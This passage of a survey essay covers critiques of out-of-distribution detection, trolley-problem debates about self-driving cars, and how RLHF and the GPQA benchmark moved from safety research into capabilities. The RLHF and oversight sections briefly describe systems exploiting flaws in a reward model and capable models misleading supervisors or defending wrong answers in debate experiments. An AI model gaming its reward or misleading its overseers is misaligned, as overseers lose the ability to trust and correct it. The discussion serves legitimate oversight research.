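Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better formulas cannot repair this approach. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs gives two probabilities that must add up to 1, so scores of 4 for cat and 0 for dog always produce 98% cat. An aeroplane gets the same result if it has the features that the network uses to separate cats from dogs. Training did nothing to prevent this, because it never required the network to distinguish cats and dogs from anything else.

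Other methods measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data, instead of using the probabilities. Li and colleagues tested one of these methods on a network that classified aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its AUROC for detecting dogs as out-of-distribution was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The network was never trained to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features almost entirely overlapped.

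Familiar inputs can also look unfamiliar. A classifier may be unsure how to label a photograph that contains several objects, even though its training data included many such photographs. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, methods based on confidence missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

The paper also considers the obvious repairs:

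- Researchers can train the network to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images. This improved detection on most benchmarks but reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered images of familiar classes, which people usually want the network to recognise.
- They can add an "anything else" class. With cups and skyscrapers as its examples, a network that had learned keyboards and porcupines could reject bottles, but not hamsters.
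- They can measure how much the network's answers depend on having limited data. With enough data that uncertainty disappears, but unfamiliar objects still exist.
- They can use much larger networks. These did better, and Li and colleagues recommend training on many classes if people use a classifier at all.

To estimate how much error would remain under any method, the researchers trained an "oracle" on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. With the largest network, it still had over 5% error on a hard test. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because the oracle could draw only a flat boundary between the two groups and a curved one might separate them better. The dog experiment is more convincing because it shows directly why the information may be missing.

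Li and colleagues' alternative is to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this depends on how likely the input would be under the new distribution as well as the old one. The estimate therefore requires a description of what new inputs look like. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in driving, for example, new inputs differ every time, so this question, though better, may have no general answer either.

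### What ordinary accuracy explains

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) asked how much the specialised methods added in the closely related task of spotting images from classes absent in training. Across the standard benchmarks, a classifier's accuracy on the classes it was trained on had a correlation of 0.95 with its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar ones. Across more varied networks on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 when the new classes resembled the training classes and 0.63 when they did not.

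They then improved the simple baseline by training the classifier better and using its largest raw score instead of its largest probability. On the TinyImageNet benchmark, this raised the AUROC from 57.7% to 83.0%, compared with 79.3% for the best specialised method. When they gave a leading specialised method similar training, its average result was within 0.03 percentage points of the baseline's. Much of the reported progress in spotting new classes may therefore have come from better ordinary classification.

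Vaze and colleagues suggest that accurate classifiers have more trustworthy confidence. That explains why their confidence is lower when they might confuse two familiar classes, but Li and colleagues would reply that it doesn't explain how they detect objects from a third, unfamiliar class. A simpler explanation is that accurate networks learn richer features, some of which also distinguish new objects from familiar ones. Both groups could accept this explanation, which also means that a developer can improve detection by building a better classifier, without a specialised detection method.

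### The case for imperfect detectors

Defenders can answer that a detector can be useful without being right in principle. Many methods work on an existing classifier without further training, which *BootOOD* (2025) gives as a reason for their wide adoption. Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 scans, of which 100 are of an unfamiliar kind. A detector that misses 60% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would send 535 scans to a doctor, including 40 unfamiliar ones. A random selection of 535 would include about five. The detector is useful, but it would still miss 60 unfamiliar scans, so it would be dangerous to assume that every scan it does not flag is familiar.

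Some poor results also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose supposedly unfamiliar images included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still presents its findings as support for Li and colleagues, because it too reports a large gap between ordinary detectors and an oracle.

It is less clear how far the benefits extend. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks and found that many worked less well on networks trained in nonstandard ways. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, every detector given no examples of unfamiliar data had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance across 264 settings. Because materials data differ greatly from photographs, this result is stronger evidence against assuming that detectors transfer to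 other kinds of data than against using them on images.

### Finding the flaw by proof or by asking again

Disentanglement researchers had stated their aim as a probability model, so it was possible to prove that the data alone could not determine the answer. The proof also showed what was missing, so researchers could add it. Without the proof, the results from the 12,600 models would have been less decisive, because they covered only six methods and someone could always have proposed another.

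Li and colleagues instead asked what a classifier's confidence measures. Their argument needed no new mathematics, and a sceptic could have made the core of it in 2016 from the formula for the baseline. But such an argument is easier to set aside when a detector seems to work. New detectors have continued to appear, including *MahaVar* (2026), whose developers expect it to contribute to safer driving and medical imaging. Researchers choose the unfamiliar images in a benchmark, so a hospital can't use a high score to estimate how often it will see a new disease that looks like a known one.

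## Trolley problems in the ethics of self-driving cars, 2014 to 2026

The debate about the ethics of self-driving cars also came to rely on test cases that philosophers had invented decades earlier for a different purpose.

### From abortion to crash algorithms

In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can steer towards five people on one track or one person on another. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who developed the problem from 1976, added a case in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people think it would be wrong to push him, even though one person again dies instead of five. The trolley problem is to explain why people judge the two cases differently.

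Foot was writing about abortion. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) explains that readers had fewer fixed opinions about trams, so the tram case let Foot examine a principle more calmly. She argued that the duty not to harm people usually outweighs the duty to help them. The tram driver will harm somebody on either track and may choose the lesser harm, but someone who pushes the large man harms him in order to help the others.

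By 2012 writers were applying cases like the trolley problem to self-driving cars. In one such case, a group of pedestrians runs into the road, and the car must either hit them or swerve and kill its passenger. A human driver would react by reflex, but a programmer can decide months in advance. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) accepted that such situations seemed unlikely. They argued that with millions of cars on the road even unlikely events would happen, and that programmers needed rules for them even if they didn't.

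### The car people praise and the car they would buy

Between June and November 2015, Bonnefon and his co-authors ran six online surveys of people in the United States. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, with 451 participants, approval depended on how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save, and averaged 23% when it would save only one.

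The third survey asked 259 people to imagine riding with somebody else, in some cases a family member. They still tended to approve of the sacrifice, but they didn't want to buy a car that would do this. On a scale from 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them and their relative to minimise casualties.

Bonnefon and colleagues described a social dilemma in which each person would like other people's cars to minimise casualties but would prefer to ride in one that protects its own passengers. A government could require every car to minimise casualties, but participants disliked that idea. In the sixth survey, 393 people gave a median likelihood of 59 for buying an unregulated car and 21 for a regulated one. The researchers warned that such a rule might lead to more deaths than it prevented if it delayed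 safer cars.

The survey answers were stated intentions about a product that no respondent could buy. The researchers said the answers reflected public sentiment at the start of a new issue and might not last. Their scenarios also left out uncertainty about what would happen after the car swerved.

### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers then joined a much larger project. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, reported on a website, launched in June 2016, that showed visitors a self-driving car about to kill one of two groups and asked what it should do. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. It varied nine factors:

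- humans or pets;
- more or fewer characters;
- young or old;
- men or women;
- fit or less fit;
- higher or lower social status;
- passengers or pedestrians;
- pedestrians crossing legally or illegally;
- staying on course or swerving.

There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, too many to test one by one, so the site generated them partly at random. Each session had 13 dilemmas, of which one was entirely random and two focused on each of the first six factors in the list. The site also varied the last three factors at random in every dilemma.

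Random variation makes the effect of one factor fairly easy to estimate. For age, the researchers calculated

ΔP = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old),

averaged over the other features of the dilemmas. Dilemmas with young characters should contain about the same mix of lawful pedestrians, passengers and so on as those with old characters, so these features roughly cancel out. The result was 0.49. When a visitor must choose between a younger and an older group, the two probabilities add up to 1, so they are about 0.745 and 0.255. Visitors spared the younger group roughly three times in four.

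Visitors also strongly preferred sparing humans over pets and more characters over fewer, but only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and staying on course. Among the 492,921 visitors who answered questions about themselves, differences in age, sex, education, income, politics and religion didn't reverse any of the nine preferences.

The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They put each country's nine effects on a common scale and treated them as coordinates, so countries with similar answers lay close together. A clustering program started with every country in its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups whose union added least to the spread within groups. Three large clusters emerged:

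- a Western one, with North America and much of Europe;
- an Eastern one, with countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia;
- a Southern one, with Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Visitors in countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally.

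Visitors chose to take part, so they weren't a representative sample of any country, and Awad and colleagues told policymakers not to treat the data as the final word. Each effect is also an average over the dilemmas that the website generated, weighted by how often it generated each kind. Those proportions don't resemble what happens on roads, and a perfect sample of the world's population wouldn't change that.

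### Crashes without two known outcomes

Critics first objected to the certainty built into the dilemmas. In 2016 the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids pointed out that the outcomes in trolley cases are known in advance, whereas nobody can be sure what will happen if a car swerves. They also objected that trolley cases ignore legal liability. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (Basl and Behrends, 2020) summarises both objections. Awad and colleagues conceded the point about certainty. Their dilemmas assumed that a car could tell with 100% certainty who was a child and who would die, an assumption they called "technologically unrealistic" but necessary to keep the project manageable.

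A self-driving car also makes many decisions before a crash. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) expected engineers to model driving as a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a model, the car can't observe the true state of the world, so it estimates the probability of each possible state and updates these estimates as sensor readings arrive. At each step it chooses the action with the best expected result, counting both immediate and later rewards.

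Suppose the car detects a shape by the kerb that may be a child about to step out. Suppose also that hitting the child would cause 1,000 units of harm, and that slowing down would prevent the collision but cause 1 unit of harm through delay. The car should slow down whenever the probability that the child will step out is above 1 in 1,000. If it does, it may never have to choose whom to hit.

The industry made a similar argument. In the World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018), Karl Iagnemma, who ran a self-driving car company, argued that a driver faces a real trolley problem only if they notice the collision early enough to consider alternatives, have only one alternative, which also kills somebody, and still have time to take it. He called this combination "vanishingly unlikely" and added that such crashes never appear in the news or in court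 decisions. Iagnemma had a commercial interest in calming the public. His point about news and court decisions is also the weaker of the two because, as Awad and his co-authors had noted, drivers who die can't report that they faced a dilemma, and survivors may not have realised it.

Basl and Behrends think uncertainty isn't enough to make trolley cases irrelevant, because a case can easily include it. Pulling the switch might have an 80% chance of diverting the trolley, for example, and the Moral Machine could have asked about such cases. They think machine learning, which modern cars rely on, poses a harder problem. A developer can't simply insert the right answer to one dilemma but has to choose training examples, and more examples of unavoidable crashes could make the car worse at ordinary driving. A team that wants to save as many lives as possible might therefore decide not to train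 for dilemmas at all, even if the car then sometimes hit five people instead of one.

A survey of 406 people in November 2021 tested whether more realistic conditions would change the answers. Each participant saw eight dilemmas from the viewpoint of a driver, a pedestrian or an observer. About half had only 15 seconds for each answer, and everyone could choose "no preference", an option the Moral Machine hadn't offered. In 62.5% of cases, participants wanted the car to swerve, which would spare the pedestrians but endanger its passengers. They wanted it to continue in 18.6% and had no preference in 18.9%. Time pressure made people more likely to choose swerving.

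Participants still preferred to save larger groups and people who obeyed the traffic signals, as visitors to the Moral Machine had. The viewpoint made no significant difference. The survey is good evidence that the format affects the size of the preferences, but it doesn't suggest that the main ones weren't real. It also used still pictures and collisions that were certain to happen, so it was only a little closer to real driving.

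### A dilemma as a test of ethics

In 2017 a team that included Awad and Rahwan described a system that could turn the survey data into decisions. It used the choices of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine to model their preferences, then combined those preferences, much as in an election, to pick an outcome for a new dilemma. The team argued that the system could make "credible decisions on ethical dilemmas".

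LaCroix thinks using trolley problems as a benchmark for self-driving cars confuses a thought experiment with a validation test. Philosophers change one detail of a trolley case to see whether people's intuitions change, and then look for an explanation. They choose dilemmas that have no agreed answer, but a benchmark needs correct answers. The obvious source for these is the average opinion of people surveyed about the dilemmas. A car with a high score would then agree with those people, but might not behave ethically.

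This is a problem of construct validity, and it also affects tests of language models, including the ETHICS benchmark. LaCroix considers the reply that there are no moral facts, in which case public opinion may be the best available standard. He accepts that someone who believes this could use the data to measure social acceptability, but objects that researchers often present the result as a measure of ethics.

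The objection is convincing against the 2017 system, or at least against the claims made for it. It is less convincing against the Moral Machine itself. LaCroix reports that Awad described the original project as purely descriptive, and a survey of opinion doesn't need a correct answer.

### Popular preferences and rules for a fleet

Knowing what people prefer doesn't settle what a car should do. In *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019), Jaques gives the example that a majority preference for sparing the rich wouldn't justify killing the poor. She also blames the Moral Machine website for inviting such answers. If the only visible difference between two people is that one is a doctor and the other is homeless, a visitor who has to choose between them will probably choose on that basis.

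Her main argument is that an algorithm is a policy for every car that runs it, so the right question is what sort of world the policy would create. If cars always swerved to avoid children, even when this meant hitting an elderly person, old people would be in constant danger in a supermarket car park full of running children, and many would stop going there. If cars swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, the road would become the safer place to walk. If they gave less protection to people who cross illegally, the policy would in effect punish jaywalking with death.

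These examples assume that cars often have to choose between victims. If they do so only once in many millions of kilometres, elderly shoppers have little to fear from the rule, though they could still object to what it implies about them. Jaques's method is more useful than her examples, because people who think about a policy can consider guardrails, better-placed crossings and clear sightlines. These options aren't available to a driver in the last second before a crash, or to a designer who can only choose between two victims.

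### Whether the debate puts people off safer cars

Furey and Hill (2020) argue in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* that the project could lead to deaths by delaying the adoption of self-driving cars. If these cars become much safer than human drivers, any delay means more deaths. They argue that the Moral Machine led people to believe they must choose between a moral car and one that protects their family.

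Furey and Hill think this conflict arises mostly from the choice of cases. Most people accept that a parent may refuse to divert a trolley towards their own children to save five strangers. In another of their examples, a car that can't stop must hit one of two vehicles, and only one of the passengers is wearing a seat belt. To save the most lives, the car would have to hit the vehicle carrying the belted passenger, who is more likely to survive, but it seems wrong to penalise somebody for being careful. If morality includes family obligations and this kind of fairness, the moral car may be one that people would buy.

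The 2015 surveys don't fit this argument well. Participants who imagined a relative in the car still rated the sacrifice as moral, and still didn't want to buy the car. Furey and Hill also don't measure how the project changed demand. They answer the objection that the debate began before the Moral Machine by saying that public attention rose sharply around its launch, but that doesn't show that the website made anyone less willing to use a self-driving car. The 2021 survey gives the argument some indirect support. Participants became less willing to use such a car after reading about crashes, and more willing after seeing how it compared with human drivers. But they read about ordinary crashes rather than trolley dilemmas, so the effect of the dilemmas remains uncertain.

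### The case for dilemmas

Defenders don't have to claim that trolley problems are common. Roff reports the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that such cases isolate particular questions, such as whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. Physicists study frictionless surfaces for a similar reason. Lin also thinks that programmers carry more responsibility than drivers because they have time to get the decision right. In 2020, the philosopher Geoff Keeling similarly defended trolley cases as a way to find out which considerations should count in more complicated situations.

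A second defence, made by Awad and colleagues, is that a car has to divide risk among the people around it even when harm is only possible. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan developed this in 2019 with the example of bull bars, the rigid metal frames on the front of some vehicles. Bull bars may protect the people inside but make a collision more dangerous for pedestrians. Fitting them helps determine who dies across thousands of collisions, even though nobody chooses a particular victim.

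A car's position in its lane can have the same effect. In an invented example, a fleet's cars pass between a cyclist and a lorry 100 million times. Driving in the middle of the gap kills four cyclists and one passenger, while keeping closer to the lorry kills two cyclists and two passengers. The second policy saves one life overall but transfers some risk from cyclists to passengers, and someone has to decide whether that is fair. An ordinary manoeuvre can therefore involve a trolley problem even though no car ever has to choose between two certain deaths.

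The third defence is political. People may react angrily the first time a self-driving car kills a child in a situation that looks like a choice, and Awad and colleagues wanted governments to be ready beforehand to explain their rules.

Germany provides the best evidence that the debate could be useful. In 2017 a government ethics commission published rules for automated driving, which Awad and his co-authors compared with their results. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as most visitors to the Moral Machine did. Rule 9 forbids distinctions based on personal features such as age, although sparing the young was one of the strongest preferences in the data. The same rule leaves open whether a car may be programmed to sacrifice a few people to save many. The commission also held that real dilemmas depend too much on the situation for anyone to standardise the answers.

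The commission therefore took some limits from the debate but declined to write a general solution to the trolley problem. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving kept the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. Iagnemma thought people could have reached this conclusion by common sense, and he may be right. But judging by the Moral Machine data, many people would have chosen differently, so the rule was worth stating.

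### How far the debate missed the real dangers

LaCroix lists 38 works, most of them from 2015 onwards, that cite Foot's paper in connection with autonomous vehicles, and several more that discuss trolley problems without citing her. Basl and Behrends say that accident scenarios "dominated" both public and academic discussion. Neither source counts the whole literature, so the share that dealt with dilemmas is hard to estimate.

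The first known death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving car had little in common with the dilemmas. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to LaCroix, the system kept changing its classification of her, and its software made no allowance for jaywalkers. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, which was enough time to stop. The board mainly blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of drivers.

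Better recognition and earlier braking by the car, or better supervision by managers, could have prevented Herzberg's death. Nobody had to choose between her and another victim. The most relevant ethical question was whether Uber should have tested the car on public roads in that condition.

American regulators have since had similar concerns about fleets without safety drivers. In 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several cities, recalled its software after cars hit gates and chains, and again after cars drove past stopped school buses. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough while children were arriving. These cases all concern everyday caution, though a few cases can't prove that dilemmas never happen.

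### An illustrative comparison of expected harm

A simple calculation shows why everyday choices can matter more than dramatic ones. All the frequencies and risks in it are invented for illustration.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres in front of a car that takes t = 0.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at b = 7 metres per second squared. The distance it needs to stop from speed v is

d = vt + v²/2b.

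At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, the stopping distance is 5.6 + 8.8 = 14.4 metres, so the car stops just in time. At 50 km/h it is 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 such encounters a year and that 4% of pedestrians hit at 32 km/h die. Driving at 40 km/h instead of 50 would save 40 lives a year. If the fleet also faced 10 forced choices a year, and a perfect moral rule saved one life in each, the rule would save 10 lives. The fleet would need to face 40 forced choices a year for the rule to save as many lives as the lower speed.

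The same figures can illustrate the training problem that Basl and Behrends describe. If the fleet drives at 50 and training for forced choices makes sudden encounters 25% more frequent, 10 more pedestrians die, which cancels the gain from the moral rule.

Different assumptions could reverse the comparison. The lower speed also means that everyone in the fleet arrives later. How much delay to accept to save 40 lives is a moral question too, which the Moral Machine did not cover.

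### What engineers and ethicists do instead

There is little sign that the trolley framing changed how engineers build cars. Iagnemma wrote in 2018 that the engineers and lawyers working on the technology largely saw it as a distraction at best. The 2017 voting system was a research project, and no manufacturer is known to use it to choose victims. Regulators showed more interest. In September 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked companies to certify that they had considered ethical issues, and Germany later wrote its rules.

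If the framing misdirected anyone, it was mainly ethicists, journalists and the public. Critics objected early, and some proposed alternatives. In 2018 the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich recommended studying mundane situations, such as how a car should approach a crossing when it can't see everyone who might step out. Ethicists could have studied these from the start. The surveys achieved much of their narrower aim of finding out what people thought about crashes, but they became misleading when researchers and journalists treated the answers as a guide to how cars should drive.

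Later work has moved the ethical question into the planning of ordinary movement. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) is about how a car chooses its path, and its references include both John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and engineering work on proving that a planned movement is safe. One of these is a 2017 model by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which gives a formal definition of a safe distance. In a simplified version, a car travelling at speed v behind another at speed u should keep a gap of at least

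d = vρ + v²/2b − u²/2B,

where ρ is its response time, b is the braking it can rely on, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the car ahead.

If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5, b = 6 and B = 8, the gap is 10 + 33.3 − 25 = 18.3 metres. With B = 7, it falls to 14.8 metres. The shorter gap lets more cars use the road, but the car behind may crash if the one ahead brakes harder than expected. An engineer can measure how hard cars brake, but the measurements alone don't determine how much risk passengers should bear for the sake of faster traffic.

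## Safety work that became a capabilities target, 2017 to 2026

Critics say some safety research succeeded but mainly helped companies build and sell more powerful AI. Two examples are a training method that helped turn language models into products and a set of exam questions that developers now use to compare those products. This complaint differs from the usual one about trolley problems or small image perturbations, which is that the work did too little for its stated aim.

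### Learning a goal from comparisons

Early AI safety researchers worried about how to write down everything people value as a utility function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) proposed learning the goal from people instead. One example was a robot that scrambles an egg. A good scrambled egg is hard to define in terms of the robot's sensor readings, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one.

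Their method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps, which run side by side throughout training:

1. *Compare.* A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each lasting one or two seconds, and chooses the better one.
2. *Fit a reward model.* A second neural network learns to assign rewards that predict the person's choices.
3. *Optimise.* The system learns by reinforcement learning to collect as much of this predicted reward as it can, which produces new behaviour to compare.

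In the second step, let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that the network assigns to the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the totals are 2 and 1, P, the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip, is about 73%. The training penalty is −log of the probability assigned to the person's choice, which is 0.31 if they pick the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. The researchers compared this method to the Elo ratings used in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answered at random.

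The researchers tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and most tasks needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward formula. The researchers had to keep collecting comparisons during training because otherwise the system could exploit mistakes in the reward model, which was another instance of Goodhart's law, with the reward model as the proxy.

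The paper gave a safety reason for the work, citing concerns that AI systems' objectives might not match human values. It also gave a capabilities reason, which was that reinforcement learning could have a much greater impact if it no longer needed a well-specified reward. The two reasons were hard to separate because a system that does what people want is both safer and more useful.

Christiano and colleagues listed earlier studies of learning from human ratings or rankings, going back to 2011, and described their own contribution as making this approach work with deep learning on much harder tasks.

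### A small model that people preferred to a large one

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, with 175 billion weights. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of web pages rather than to do what a user asks. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's attempts. It first trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples, then fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained GPT-3 further to score well on it. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

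The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion weights, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was also given a prompt with worked examples.

InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on one benchmark. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs, but it was no less biased. Its scores fell on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team called this drop an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing in some of the original training.

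RLHF therefore made GPT-3 much more useful without clearly raising its general capability. If the method sped up AI progress, it probably did so indirectly, by making language models worth selling.

OpenAI used RLHF again for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Two months later, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that RLHF played a crucial part in the launch, because earlier chatbots were often offensive and ChatGPT was polite enough for users, governments and the media to welcome it. He thinks ChatGPT's success helped start a heavily funded race to build superintelligent AI.

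### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023), Christiano defended his decision to work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in what might go wrong with such training. He wanted to show that it was practical and then work on its weaknesses, mainly that people may be unable to judge what a very capable system is doing.

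He claimed several benefits:

- Researchers could study real failures of a working method instead of arguing about imagined ones.
- More ambitious proposals use the same machinery. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and the judge's verdict serves as the reward.
- Safety researchers gained experience in turning theory into working systems, which they would need for any later proposal.

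Christiano thought the main harm from RLHF research, faster AI progress, was small. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their profits. He also thought that holding back useful products would lead people to underestimate AI, then invest more suddenly when they realized their mistake. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

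He also considered the objection that RLHF hides problems, since it trains models to avoid behaviour that looks bad, and some bad behaviour looks fine. He replied that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF. He added that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its supervisor, one of the failures researchers most need to understand.

### Would chat products have come anyway?

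The most detailed reply came from a commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, who had been arguing for about two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have, and attributed at least half of this effect to RLHF.

Christiano and the commenter disagreed about what would have happened without the early safety work. Christiano expected much the same history. He thought John Schulman, whose team he credited with building ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good, and that even a chatbot trained only on good example conversations would have caused a similar sensation. In his view, people had not noticed how capable language models had become, and would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. The commenter expected a longer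 delay and a worse product, and argued that among capabilities-focused laboratories, only OpenAI and Anthropic, which many former OpenAI staff had joined, had built their own RLHF systems. The commenter added that training only on example conversations would have given developers less control over what a chatbot said, which had been a serious problem for earlier chatbots.

Ouyang and colleagues provided some evidence on how much RLHF adds to imitation by comparing InstructGPT with a model trained only to imitate the contractors' answers. The contractors preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with "nearly as well". But InstructGPT was trained on rankings as well as example answers, so it used more human work, and the comparison did not show what imitation alone would have achieved with the same amount. The preference rate also does not show how large the difference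 was, or whether customers would have paid for it.

The other comparisons are weaker. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, but the two models may also have learned from different data. The commenter cited Sydney, Microsoft's erratic early chatbot, as a product without RLHF, but this was a guess. A reply in the same discussion argued that Microsoft could have trained Sydney much better by having it imitate highly rated answers.

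Even the main alternative to RLHF used human feedback. Text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate answers selected using human ratings, so it does not show what was possible without human feedback.

Christiano and the commenter disagreed less once they gave numbers. The commenter guessed that investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that the release of ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four. The commenter's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the extra money would go to companies aiming directly at AGI. The commenter was even more worried that Google and Microsoft would now race each other. These were all rough guesses, but both agreed that the effect was to bring AGI forward by weeks or months.

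Another participant argued that Christiano's work made no difference if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing something earlier is itself a difference, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good answer, but the earlier timing affects the harm too. If RLHF arrived a year early, companies had an extra year to sell it, just as safety researchers had an extra year to study it.

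Christiano conceded that the benefits of being early were smaller than he had hoped. Most follow-up research on debate and similar methods did not work well with models of GPT-3's generation. He had expected interesting results from models about 100 times smaller than those that proved necessary. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on something better suited to small models. He considered this the most convincing argument that the work had not had much impact.

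### An exam for supervisors

In November 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They built it for research on scalable oversight, which asks how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A typical experiment would work like this:

1. A supervisor from another field receives a question they cannot answer.
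2. An AI model that knows more about the subject explains its answer, perhaps while a second model criticises it.
3. The supervisor decides what to believe, and the researchers check the decision against the experts' answer.

The questions were well suited to testing oversight methods. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the question's field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. A successful oversight method would raise the second group's accuracy close to the first group's, or above it.

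The best system based on GPT-4 scored only 39%, and guessing among the four options would give 25%. So the models available in 2023 were hardly better at answering the questions than the people who were supposed to practise supervising them.

Better models soon arrived, and their developers began to use GPQA as a test of scientific reasoning. It was very hard, experts had checked the answers, and a computer could mark it. Most developers report scores on a subset called Diamond. *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a page that tracks scores, describes the subset as 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, and lists the score of PhD-level experts as 69.7%. In September 2024 OpenAI presented its o1 model as the first to beat such experts on Diamond.

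By September 2026, recent models had almost no room left to improve on GPQA. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra's score as 96.0% and those of five other recent models as between 92.6% and 95.3%, a difference of about seven questions between the highest and lowest scores. OpenAI now led with newer tests and put GPQA in a table near the end.

### What oversight researchers used

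Nobody seems to have published a count of the oversight experiments that used GPQA, so it is unclear how far the dataset served its original purpose. Several well-known debate experiments used another dataset, QuALITY, which tests understanding of a long passage. The judge could not see the passage, so the debaters could easily help by quoting it.

Researchers have since studied questions where the judge sees all the same text as the debaters but is less capable. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested this in a large study that used weaker language models as judges. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. But on the question sets with no hidden passage, they were about as accurate after a debate as when they answered alone.

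If a model scores 96% on GPQA Diamond and gives its own answers, a supervisor who always agrees will also be right 96% of the time, and an oversight method can correct only about eight answers. But researchers can instead tell the model which answer to defend. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes earlier consultancy experiments in which the answer was assigned at random. A highly capable model may be especially good at defending a wrong answer, so GPQA could still test whether supervisors notice that it is wrong.

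In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) avoided this design because it can make consultancy look artificially weak. They let each model argue for its own view, so they needed tasks on which strong models often fail. They judged that models could now do graduate-level science, found most other available benchmarks saturated or unreliably labelled, and chose programming problems and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

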